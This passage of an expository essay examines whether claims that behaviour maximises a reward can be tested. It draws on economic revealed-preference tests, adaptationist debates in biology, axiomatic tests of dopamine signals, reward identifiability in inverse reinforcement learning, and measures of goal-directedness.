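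Internal states also partly meet one of Chomsky's objections to Skinner. Chomsky thought that predicting a complex organism's behaviour normally requires knowing how it processes information, including the role of its inborn structure. Reinforcement learning allows for such structure, but it does not specify what a child must have to learn a language, which is what Chomsky wanted to know.

His objection to the word "reinforcement" is separate, because a theory can include internal states and still leave the reward unspecified. Hanson raised this with Sutton in the AIhub interview. When a child says "we go to the store" about yesterday and his mother corrects him to "we went", the child often keeps saying "go", and it is hard to identify the reward. Sutton replied that reinforcement learning is not behaviourism because it studies what happens inside the mind, though he added that he had not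 studied the old controversy carefully. His reply addresses the behaviourists' ban on talking about the mind but does not answer Hanson's question.

Silver and colleagues have a better answer because they define reward as a number received from the environment. This excludes some of Skinner's examples, such as a writer reinforced by future readers, because a writer can't receive a number after death. The definition also avoids one way of making the claim in the article's title trivial. Skinner's reinforcers strengthen behaviour by definition, but an agent can receive numbers for years without learning from them. Chomsky's objection doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because its programmers wrote down the reward before training began.

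For animals and people, the definition only postpones the problem. The agent's own body counts as part of its environment, so a theorist can still suppose that a child's body produces a pleasant signal whenever the child speaks correctly. To make this claim testable, the theorist would have to name the reward and test it in Meehl's way. For example, the proposal might be that children learn grammar because they find it rewarding to be understood. Researchers could check whether being understood also strengthens other responses, such as pointing or pressing a button that plays a word. They could then check whether it favours "went" over "goed". Parents usually understand both, so it probably would not, even if it did strengthen the other responses.

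## How do other sciences make maximisation claims testable?

Meehl avoided circularity by identifying a reinforcer in one situation and testing it in another. Economists, biologists and neuroscientists have faced the same problem because they also explain behaviour by quantities they can't observe directly or can adjust to fit the data. Economists have developed the mathematics furthest, and they began with a claim about self-interest that a theorist could defend against any observation.

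### Self-interest by definition

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest, though he did not believe this about people in general. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen asked why economists had kept such an unrealistic principle. Part of his answer was that we can define a person's interests so that every choice furthers them.

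If you choose x when you could have had y, the economist says that you have "revealed" a preference for x, and defines your utility as any set of numbers that gives higher values to the options you prefer. A woman who gives her lunch to a hungry stranger has revealed a preference for giving it away, so she has maximised her own utility, as she would have if she had eaten it. Sen remarked that egoists, "raving" altruists and class-conscious militants all maximise their own utility by this standard, and that Joseph Butler had argued against the idea in his sermons 250 years earlier.

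Sen thought this approach assumed both too little and too much. It infers what people want only from their choices, ignoring other evidence such as what they say. It also treats every choice as a sign of the chooser's own welfare, although a man may visit a tedious aunt out of duty.

Even so, Sen agreed with the economist Paul Samuelson that the theory is not meaningless, because it requires people's choices to be consistent. If someone picks x over y and then immediately picks y over x, their choices do not fit any fixed ranking. But Sen doubted that economists could apply this test outside the laboratory. People like variety, so choosing tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday need not be a contradiction, and tastes may change over longer periods. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted,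 and some who thought it "patently false".

### Two purchases that no sensible utility function fits

Prices make the consistency test more informative, because they show which other purchases a buyer could have afforded. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) warn in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases, since a buyer who is indifferent between everything can't make a mistake. This function corresponds to the all-zero reward. Economists rule it out by adding a restriction, usually that more of a good is better.

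Suppose a shop sells two goods, and a buyer visits it twice.

| Visit | Prices | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other visit's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 units | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 units | 10 | 8 |

On the first visit she could have bought 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second for 8, then spent the remaining 2 on two more units of the second, giving her 2 and 6. She bought 4 and 2 instead, so 4 and 2 must be at least as good to her as 2 and 6, which is better than 2 and 4. By the same reasoning, her second visit implies that 2 and 4 is better than 4 and 2. Each purchase would need a higher utility than the other, so no utility function on which more is better can fit both visits.

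With more visits, the contradiction may involve a longer chain, in which A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is strictly better than A. A buyer's purchases satisfy the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, if they contain no such cycle. Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some increasing utility function explains them all.

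Afriat's theorem also provides a way to find the function. For each visit t, we look for a utility level u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which we can think of as the value of an extra unit of money on that visit. For every pair of visits s and t, these numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of purchase s at the prices of visit t − amount spent on visit t)

For our buyer, the two conditions are u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

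A second buyer with the same budget buys 2 and 6 units on the first visit and 6 and 2 on the second. Each purchase would have cost 14 at the other visit's prices, which is more than her budget of 10. The conditions hold if both utilities are 0 and both λs are 1. If a and b are the amounts of the two goods, one utility function that fits her choices is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. On the first visit 2a + b can't exceed her budget, so the function can't exceed 10, and her purchase reaches 10.

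As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, the theorem also implies that if any ranking without satiation fits the data, so does a continuous and concave utility function. Concave roughly means that extra units of a good add less and less utility. Finding such a function is therefore no evidence that the buyer's satisfaction tails off.

Allowing any increasing utility function still rules out some behaviour, just as allowing a reward in only one cell of the corridor ruled out all but 5 of the 16 policies. The test also assumes that the buyer's tastes stayed the same between visits, so a defender can always answer a violation by saying they changed. By Meehl's standard, the defender should then propose another observation that could confirm the change.

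Economists often measure how badly a buyer fails instead of rejecting the theory at the first violation. One measure is the *critical cost efficiency index*, which Afriat introduced in 1973. It counts an option as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest e for which the contradiction disappears. Our first buyer rejected options that cost 8 when she spent 10, so her index is 0.8, and we can describe her as a maximiser who wastes up to a fifth of her money. This tolerance is reasonable because people make mistakes, but it makes the theory easier to satisfy, and every buyer passes if e is close enough to 0.

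### Why passing can mean little

If a buyer passes Afriat's test, we should ask how likely someone who wasn't maximising anything would have been to pass. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), this idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random among the purchases that use up their budget. On average, such consumers still buy more of a good when its price falls. With 10 to spend, a random buyer takes between 0 and 5 units of a good that costs 2, or 2.5 on average. If the price falls to 1, the average rises to 5. So buying more when prices fall is little evidence that people maximise utility.

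In 1987 Stephen Bronars used random buyers to measure the *power* of a consistency test, meaning the probability that such buyers fail it. In our two-visit example, a random purchase on the first visit would have cost less than 10 at the second visit's prices if it contained more than 3⅓ units of the first good, which happens a third of the time. A random purchase on the second visit would likewise have cost less than 10 at the first visit's prices a third of the time. A violation requires both, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Eight in nine random buyers therefore pass, and if a maximiser always passes, a pass gives a Bayes factor of only 9/8 in favour of maximisation.

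The budgets can weaken the test further. If a household's income doubles while prices stay the same, it couldn't have afforded its later purchase on the earlier visit, so its choices can't contradict each other, whatever it buys. In a survey of households whose incomes rose at constant prices, every household would pass.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success in 1991 that allows for this:

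Selten score = hit rate − area

The hit rate is the share of observed people whose behaviour fits the theory. The area is the share of possible behaviour that the theory allows, which economists usually estimate from random choices. If a hundred real shoppers all passed our two-visit test, the score would be 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If 85 passed, the hit rate would still be high, but the score would be about −0.04, and the theory would have done worse than predicting that shoppers choose at random. The claim "it maximises some reward" has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so its score is always 0.

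Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to household purchases from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They wrote that when people pass, it is hard to know whether economic theory has triumphed or whether its conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". They concluded that taking the area into account can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform. A high pass rate in household data is therefore not enough to support the theory.

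Experimenters can choose the budgets that participants face, so they can design much stronger tests. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which examines whether people make several decisions separately or together, random choices would have about a 43% chance of passing one test that compares two decisions. They would have about a one in ten million chance of passing a test of the full set of choices, so a person who passes it is clearly not choosing at random. Allowing two errors raises these chances to 59% and about eight in a million.

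But random choice is only one rival to maximisation. A man who always spends half his money on each of two goods, without ever comparing bundles, satisfies GARP at any prices, because his purchases maximise the product of the two amounts. Even a powerful consistency test can't distinguish this habit from careful calculation. Afriat's theorem therefore shows that maximisation claims need not be trivial, but it doesn't separate general intelligence from conditioned skill.

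Nor does consistency in one setting seem to carry over to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares scores from economic experiments with scores from supermarket purchases and finds no correlation between them, although scores from different experiments correlate moderately. Differences in power do not explain this, because the result survives a correction of Selten's kind. If people had a general tendency to maximise, and some had more of it than others, we would expect at least some correlation. (Supermarket data are messier, though, and a shopper may be buying for a family.)

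Researchers have also begun to apply these tests to language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using theorems like Afriat's to evaluate models without an answer key, since checking whether choices are consistent doesn't require knowing which are right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also notes that Afriat's theory assumes one agent with explicit budgets, whereas experimenters testing language models must treat the context in a prompt as the budget.

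### Adaptive stories in biology

Biologists often explain a trait as maximising *fitness*, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants. Silver and colleagues likewise treat reproductive success as one possible reward behind natural intelligence. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the way biologists gave such explanations. Any dome supported by round arches has spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits of organisms are by-products, like spandrels, and that others result from chance or from limits on how bodies develop.

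Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story failed, biologists simply tried another. One of their examples was a study in which David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away. Before the eggs were laid, the returning males attacked the dummy and were also aggressive towards their mates. When he repeated the test at the same nests after laying, the males were much less aggressive. Barash argued that this was because a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have learned that the dummy was harmless, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after laying.

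Other researchers then tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds and found no such aggression towards mates. They suggested that females might be scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. This may well be true, and counting the females would help test it. But if biologists accept the new explanation without counting, they are treating both aggression and its absence as confirmation that males maximise fitness.

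John Maynard Smith had answered an earlier version of Lewontin's criticism in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that when biologists test an optimality model, they assume that nature optimises and test their specific hypotheses about which traits are possible, what selection maximises and how the trait is inherited.

Geoffrey Parker tested a maximisation claim on dung flies. A male who mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for the next female. Using measurements of fertilisation and of the time between matings, Parker calculated that the best mating time was about 41 minutes. Real males took about 36. He did not fit his prediction to the observed mating times, so it could have been badly wrong, but it was quite close. On Maynard Smith's view, the five-minute difference suggests that the model left something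 out, such as a drawback of mating, rather than that flies fail to optimise.

This reply seems right about Parker's model, but it means that such studies don't test the general claim. If researchers respond to every failed prediction by adding a constraint, and never count the failure against optimality, then "organisms maximise fitness" is a rule for building models rather than a finding.

### Can anyone test the general claim?

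Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober thought biologists could test adaptationism. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), they defined it as the claim that natural selection is the only important cause of most traits above the molecular level, and that these traits are the best available under local conditions. They proposed testing one trait at a time with a model that includes selection but no other evolutionary forces. Adaptationism is true if such models are accurate for most traits, and false if other forces are often needed.

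They required a quantitative match, because many different theories can predict that something will go up or down. The proportion of sons that parasitic wasps produce illustrates the difference. In some species, females lay their eggs in a fly pupa, and the offspring mate with each other before the daughters leave. A female alone on a pupa needs only a few sons, since extra ones would compete with their brothers. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton calculated that if n females share the site, the best proportion of sons is

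(n − 1) / 2n

For two females this is 25%. Suppose each lays 100 eggs, 25 of them male. Each then has 75 daughters, and her sons get half of the 150 matings, for a total of 150. If one female switches to 35 sons, she has 65 daughters, and her sons get 35/60 of the 140 matings, or about 82. Her total falls to about 147. If she switches to 15 sons, it falls to 145. (The exact best figure for wasps is closer to 21%, because of the way they inherit their genes.)

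Finding that wasps produce a higher proportion of sons when more females are present would support Hamilton's theory, but a cruder rule could produce the same trend. Orzack and Sober wanted both the average and individual females to match the numbers the theory predicts. If half the females produced 10% sons and the other half 40%, the average would match a prediction of 25%, although no female would be producing the optimal proportion. Orzack had helped show that genetic strains of one such wasp do differ in how they adjust the proportion of sons.

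Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher answered in 1996 that the procedure was biased in favour of adaptationism, and Orzack and Sober defended it in the same journal. Bias is a real danger if researchers can keep revising a model until it fits and then count it as a success. To prevent this, they would have to decide beforehand how many revisions to allow. The choice of traits can also introduce bias, because biologists tend to build optimality models for traits that already look well designed.

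Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2001 that biologists use "adaptationism" for three separate views: that selection is the most powerful cause of traits, that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that looking for adaptations is a good research method. Orzack and Sober's test applies only to the first. A biologist can look for adaptations, find that a trait isn't one, and still think the method useful. Someone could likewise treat the reward-is-enough hypothesis as advice about what to investigate, but the advice could be good even if the hypothesis were false.

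Glukhov objects to treating reproductive success as the reward behind intelligence. He argues that genetic variation is mostly neutral and that evolution explores possibilities without a goal, which is close to Gould and Lewontin's position. He adds that plants outweigh all other organisms and that primates usually have one baby at a time. These two examples are weaker, because plants don't compete with monkeys to leave monkey descendants, and having fewer young can increase fitness. A mother who can raise 60% of four young but only 20% of eight has more survivors from the smaller litter, 2.4 on average against 1.6. Without the survival rates, though, we could call any litter size optimal.

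### Testing for a reward signal in the brain

Neuroscientists have applied the economists' approach to *dopamine*, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In recordings from thirsty monkeys, dopamine cells responded to unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that juice followed a tone, the cells responded to the tone instead, and the cells' activity dropped if the juice did not arrive. Early experiments had suggested that dopamine measured reward itself, but these recordings led many researchers to conclude that it signals a *reward prediction error*, the difference between how rewarding an event is and how rewarding the animal expected it to be. Many reinforcement-learning programs use the same quantity to learn.

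Experimenters can't observe reward or expectation directly. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean (2008) say researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to money or juice, estimate expectations from a learning model, and test whether brain activity follows the resulting prediction error. They object that this tests all the assumptions together, and that supporters of another theory can adjust the definitions until their theory fits too. They also simulated an earlier experiment and found that reward and two versions of the prediction error followed almost the same path, so a brain area that tracked only reward would have appeared to signal prediction errors.

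Caplin and Dean instead asked what must be true of dopamine if *any* definition of reward and expectation is to work. Let δ(z, p) be the amount of dopamine released when a person receives prize z from lottery p. In their theory, release rises with the reward of the prize, falls with the expected reward of the lottery, and is the same whenever the person gets exactly what they expected. They derived three conditions, or axioms, for any two prizes z and w and any two lotteries p and q.

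| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent prize dominance | If δ(z, p) > δ(w, p), then δ(z, q) > δ(w, q) | The prize with the stronger signal in one lottery has the stronger signal in every lottery. |
| Coherent lottery dominance | If δ(z, p) > δ(z, q), then δ(w, p) > δ(w, q) | The lottery with the stronger signal for one prize has the stronger signal for every prize. |
| No surprise equivalence | δ(z, z for certain) = δ(w, w for certain) | All fully expected prizes produce the same signal. |

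Every reward-prediction-error signal must satisfy these axioms. If there are only two prizes, any signal that satisfies them also fits some version of the theory.

Suppose the prizes are winning $5 and losing $5, and a person's reward is the amount of money. With a 25% chance of winning, the expected amount is −$2.50, so a win is $7.50 better than expected and a loss is $2.50 worse. The next table compares this difference from the expected amount with a pure reward signal and a pure surprise signal, defined here as 1 minus the probability of the outcome.

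| Event | Prediction error | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, with a 25% chance of winning | 7.5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Lose, with a 25% chance of winning | −2.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Win, with a 75% chance of winning | 2.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Lose, with a 75% chance of winning | −7.5 | −5 | 0.75 |
| Certain win | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Certain loss | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The reward signal violates the third axiom, because a certain win and a certain loss produce different values. The surprise signal violates the first and second, because the less likely outcome, whether a win or a loss, produces the stronger signal. The prediction error satisfies all three, and would still do so if the person cared about losses twice as much as gains.

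*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes an experiment that Caplin, Dean, Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge ran with these two prizes and five probabilities of winning, from 0 to 1. They scanned the brains of 14 people and excluded two who moved too much. The scanner can't detect dopamine, so they measured activity in areas rich in dopamine cells or their connections. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, deep in the brain, satisfied the axioms.

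Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, reported that the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and three other regions passed the test. The anterior insula, a region folded inside the brain's outer layer, failed. They concluded that no prediction-error model could account for its activity, and suggested that it might respond to how striking an outcome is. This result is strong because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines reward, so supposing that the volunteers enjoyed losing wouldn't rescue the theory for that region.

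The positive results are weaker. Brain scans are noisy, and a region passes the third axiom when the researchers fail to find a difference, which is more likely in a small study. To estimate the signal, the researchers also treated all the volunteers' data as if it came from one person. Caplin adds that the activity in the nucleus accumbens may combine two signals with different timing, and asks whether the "rewards" and "beliefs" recovered from it are rewards and beliefs in the ordinary sense. Even a perfect prediction-error signal would show only that the brain has something it could use to learn from reward, not that the resulting behaviour maximises reward.

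The axioms can exclude the whole family of models because the experimenters fixed the prizes and told people the odds. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* extends the method to bodily responses in experiments on learned fear, partly because different learning models produce similar estimates. But the axioms assume that expectations about each lottery stay the same. While an animal is learning, its expectations change from trial to trial, and the theorist has to supply them.

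That gives theorists much more freedom, as The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* complains. Its author, whose laboratory has proposed a rival theory, cites experiments in which dopamine rises steadily during each trial, even in well-trained animals. In the original model, a prediction error late in a trial raises the expectation for earlier moments on the next trial, so late errors should disappear with enough training. Researchers have changed the model to produce a steady rise, but the new version works quite differently from the versions that explain other findings. The essay objects that research may stagnate if any version's success counts in favour of the whole family of models while no failure counts against it. The rival theory, in which animals look back for causes after a meaningful event, will need to meet the same standard.

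### Does reward repeat the errors of economic man?

Glukhov argues that the reward-is-enough hypothesis has its origins in *Homo economicus*, the model of a person who rationally pursues wealth. He thinks that model had already failed as a general account of behaviour. He notes that John Stuart Mill, who described such a person in the nineteenth century, limited the model to the effects of pursuing wealth. Glukhov considers stating such limits a mark of a good hypothesis.

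Glukhov gives innovation and crime as examples. The typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. The typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than he could have earned honestly. Glukhov acknowledges that a defender could add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the innovator's reward, but replies that once the reward includes everything that matters to entrepreneurs, we can no longer identify what they maximise or how they know they are maximising it.

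The examples count against the claim that people maximise expected income, but they don't refute the 2021 hypothesis, which doesn't equate reward with money. Someone who starts a company that is likely to lose money may be maximising something else, or may be misjudging the odds. Glukhov's argument about fulfilment is stronger, because it is Sen's complaint applied to reward. The complaint applies if a theorist adds fulfilment only after seeing someone start an unprofitable company, but not if fulfilment can be measured separately, for example by asking people about it before they decide.

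Glukhov also describes simulated markets in which traders with "zero intelligence" produce realistic results. He concludes that the rules of the market, rather than the traders, seem to be responsible. Similarly, Becker's random shoppers responded to prices because of their budgets. Both cases make it harder to infer intelligent maximisation from orderly behaviour, because a sufficiently restrictive environment can produce order among agents that maximise nothing.

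Economists, biologists and neuroscientists made their claims testable by fixing the quantity the agent maximises, its options and its constraints before they saw the data. For Hamilton's wasps, the quantity was daughters and the matings won by sons, the options were the possible proportions of sons, and the constraint was the number of females sharing the site. Afriat's test fixes the budgets and prices but requires only that the utility function treat more as better. The brain-scan experiment didn't test maximisation, but it similarly fixed the prizes and odds and permitted only a limited class of signals. A maximisation claim can therefore be testable even when the quantity is partly unknown, provided that the permitted versions of it rule out enough behaviour.

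Researchers can change any of these after a prediction fails, as Parker might have done to explain his missing five minutes, but they then need new data to test the revised claim. In the squirrel example, Silver and colleagues specify only the quantity being maximised, satiation. They don't specify which actions and abilities were available to squirrels or what squirrels would have given up for each one.

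## Can the reward a system pursues be inferred from its behaviour?

Economists can infer a utility function from purchases because they know the prices and the budget. *Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to rewards. For example, an observer who knows what a car can do watches someone drive and looks for a reward function that would make the driving optimal or nearly so. Engineers often prefer the reward to a copy of the behaviour because it is usually much shorter to write down and may still apply on roads the driver has never used. A good explanation also needs to be short and apply to new cases. If we could infer a reward from half of a squirrel's behaviour and use it to predict the other half, the claim that the squirrel maximises that reward would be informative.

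This depends on whether the reward is *identifiable*, meaning that the available data could single it out from other reward functions. Behaviour alone never rules out the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, or the indicator reward of a deterministic policy, which is 1 for the action the policy chooses and 0 for any other. Many other reward functions remain even if these are excluded.

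### Different rewards, same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour as it was. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Another is *potential shaping*, in which we pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s and add this to the reward for each step:

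γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

In the discounted total, the Φ value of each later situation is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it next acts, so the two terms cancel. This leaves only −Φ of the starting situation, which no policy can change.

Suppose the agent in our four-cell corridor earns 1 for every step spent in cell 4, with γ at 0.9. We now set Φ to 10 for cell 1 and 0 for the other cells. The optimal policy is still to go right in every cell, although the new reward function gives a bonus of 9 whenever the agent steps into cell 1, and someone reading it might conclude that the agent's goal is to be there. The bonus cancels out because the agent then loses 1 for each step it stays and 10 when it leaves. Discounted to the step on which it enters, the loss is 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9 if it stays for ever and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it leaves at once.

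If the agent always acts optimally, we have much more freedom than this. Skalse and colleagues prove that we can assign any value to each situation, choose rewards that make the agent's own actions achieve exactly those values, and make every other action worse by any amount. (They assume that the agent takes each optimal action at least sometimes, so the zero reward fits only an agent that sometimes does everything.)

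An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect agent can. Suppose it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. With β at 1, it picks the better of two options 73% of the time if their values differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. A perfect agent would pick the better option every time in both cases, so we couldn't tell how much better it was. If we know β, and the mistakes really follow this pattern, the only ambiguity left comes from potential shaping and from shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

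To see how chance matters, imagine a robot with a button that opens door A or door B with equal probability. The robot might value A at 10 and B at 0, or the reverse, or both at 5. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average in each case, so nothing the robot does in this building can separate the three rewards. If an electrician rewires the button so that it always opens door A, pressing it is worth 10, 0 or 5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Wherever actions have different effects in a new environment, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives those actions any values we choose in the new one. (The proof requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads, as well as on the situation and the action.)

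Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is often harmless to engineers. Someone who only wants a program to act optimally in the same building can use any of the three rewards. The ambiguity matters more for an explanation, because a reward that yields no definite prediction about a changed environment adds little to a record of what the robot did. Watching the robot in several environments reduces the ambiguity. After the rewiring, for example, we could see how much it would give up to press the button.

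### Behaviour as the product of a planner and a reward

That remedy works only if we know how the agent turns its reward into actions. People forget things, put off work and misjudge odds, often in systematic ways. An observer who treats these errors as random noise will conclude that someone who smokes forty cigarettes a week wants to smoke, even if she has been trying to give up.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. A person's planner includes all their rationality and biases. We see only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 12. Three pairs fit any deterministic policy, including that of a man who eats cake every evening.

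| Planner | Reward | Account of the man |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The indicator reward for his policy | He always does exactly what he wants. |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The negative of that indicator reward | He wants to do anything except what he does, and fails every time. |
| Indifferent: follows his policy whatever the reward | Zero | He wants nothing and has a fixed routine. |

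These accounts are silly, but they all reproduce his behaviour exactly. The indifferent planner ignores its reward, so we could replace the zero with any other reward function, and every reward is compatible with eating cake. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with silly hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because the silly pairs are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. They measure a pair's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the man's policy. A similarly short addition turns a program for the policy into a program for each pair in the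 table. Suppose the shortest program for his policy has a million bits and each addition takes 100. Then every fitting pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the silly ones need at most 1,000,100.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives an explanation that is just as simple. If "he likes cake and usually gets what he likes" fits someone's behaviour, so does "he hates cake and usually gets what he hates". We therefore can't distinguish a desire from its opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

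Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is longer than the silly ones, partly because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The reasonable pair also has to settle which choices count as errors, which people judge differently across cultures and even over their own lives. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, a reasonable pair that is 50 bits longer than a silly one starts out about a quadrillion times less probable. However, one could invent a programming language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest, much as one can choose a reference machine to favour a given policy in the Legg-Hutter measure. Counting running time as well as length doesn't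 help to single out the reasonable pair, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

Despite this result, looking for the simplest explanation may still lead us to a system's goal, though it can't show that we should describe it as a goal. The shortest program for a strong chess player's policy may well be "search for moves that lead to checkmate". An indifferent planner that always follows this policy then also contains the search and the goal, though not labelled as such. The pairs all predict the same behaviour, since they produce the same policy, but they differ over whether hiding the cake would help the man or harm him. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

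To choose between the pairs we need what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house that only four tens could beat, and she calls. She may want to win, and judge from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. The two rewards are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether she calls when the cards make her likely to win or when Bob's manner makes her likely to lose, but we would have to assume that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards is one. We could also show Alice Bob's hand before she decides. That would separate the two accounts if she uses what she sees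 sensibly, which is also an assumption about her planner, though a modest one.

### Agent or device?

We could also test the assumption that the system has a goal against an alternative. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as if it had beliefs and desires helps us predict some things better than others. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues more or less reliably. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability, then update those probabilities using the system's behaviour.

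A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. It is natural to describe AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose moves without searching ahead, as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a direct description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers.

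Orseau and colleagues tested the method by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent, in this test, was trying to reach one of the balloons. A device chose each move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
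| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The data could favour one hypothesis over the other because each allowed only certain explanations. If the list of goals had included staying beside a wall, the wall-follower might have been classified as an agent. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the data favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to 1. For the same path, their figures favour the device description by about a trillion to 1 if agents have to keep one goal throughout.

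The distinction between agents and devices also differs from the one between general intelligence and conditioned skill. One of our two warehouse robots has a map and the other has only a habit of turning right, but both go straight to the large parcel. An observer who lists reaching that parcel as a possible goal would therefore classify them the same way. AlphaGo's network counts as an agent however rigid its responses are.

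We also can't avoid choosing the lists by allowing every possible program. A device program could then contain a simulator for agents, so describing an agent as a device would never add more than the fixed length of the simulator. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs, but this would penalise devices for computation that agents do without penalty, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. This may work, but how borderline cases are classified will depend on the size of the penalty.

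### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two categories with a score. They define *goal-directedness* as the degree to which a system's behaviour is well predicted by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. Their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of what the system will do. One is that it acts at random. The other is that it pursues a given utility function with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the second prediction is the exp(β × value) rule, with β set to whatever number predicts best. With n available actions, the score is

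largest average, over all β, of [ln P(action, if it pursues the goal) − ln(1/n)]

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β is ln 2, because the rule then predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each side a probability of ½ would yield ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the rule predicts it perfectly when β is infinite. The average logarithm is then ln 1 = 0, so the score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

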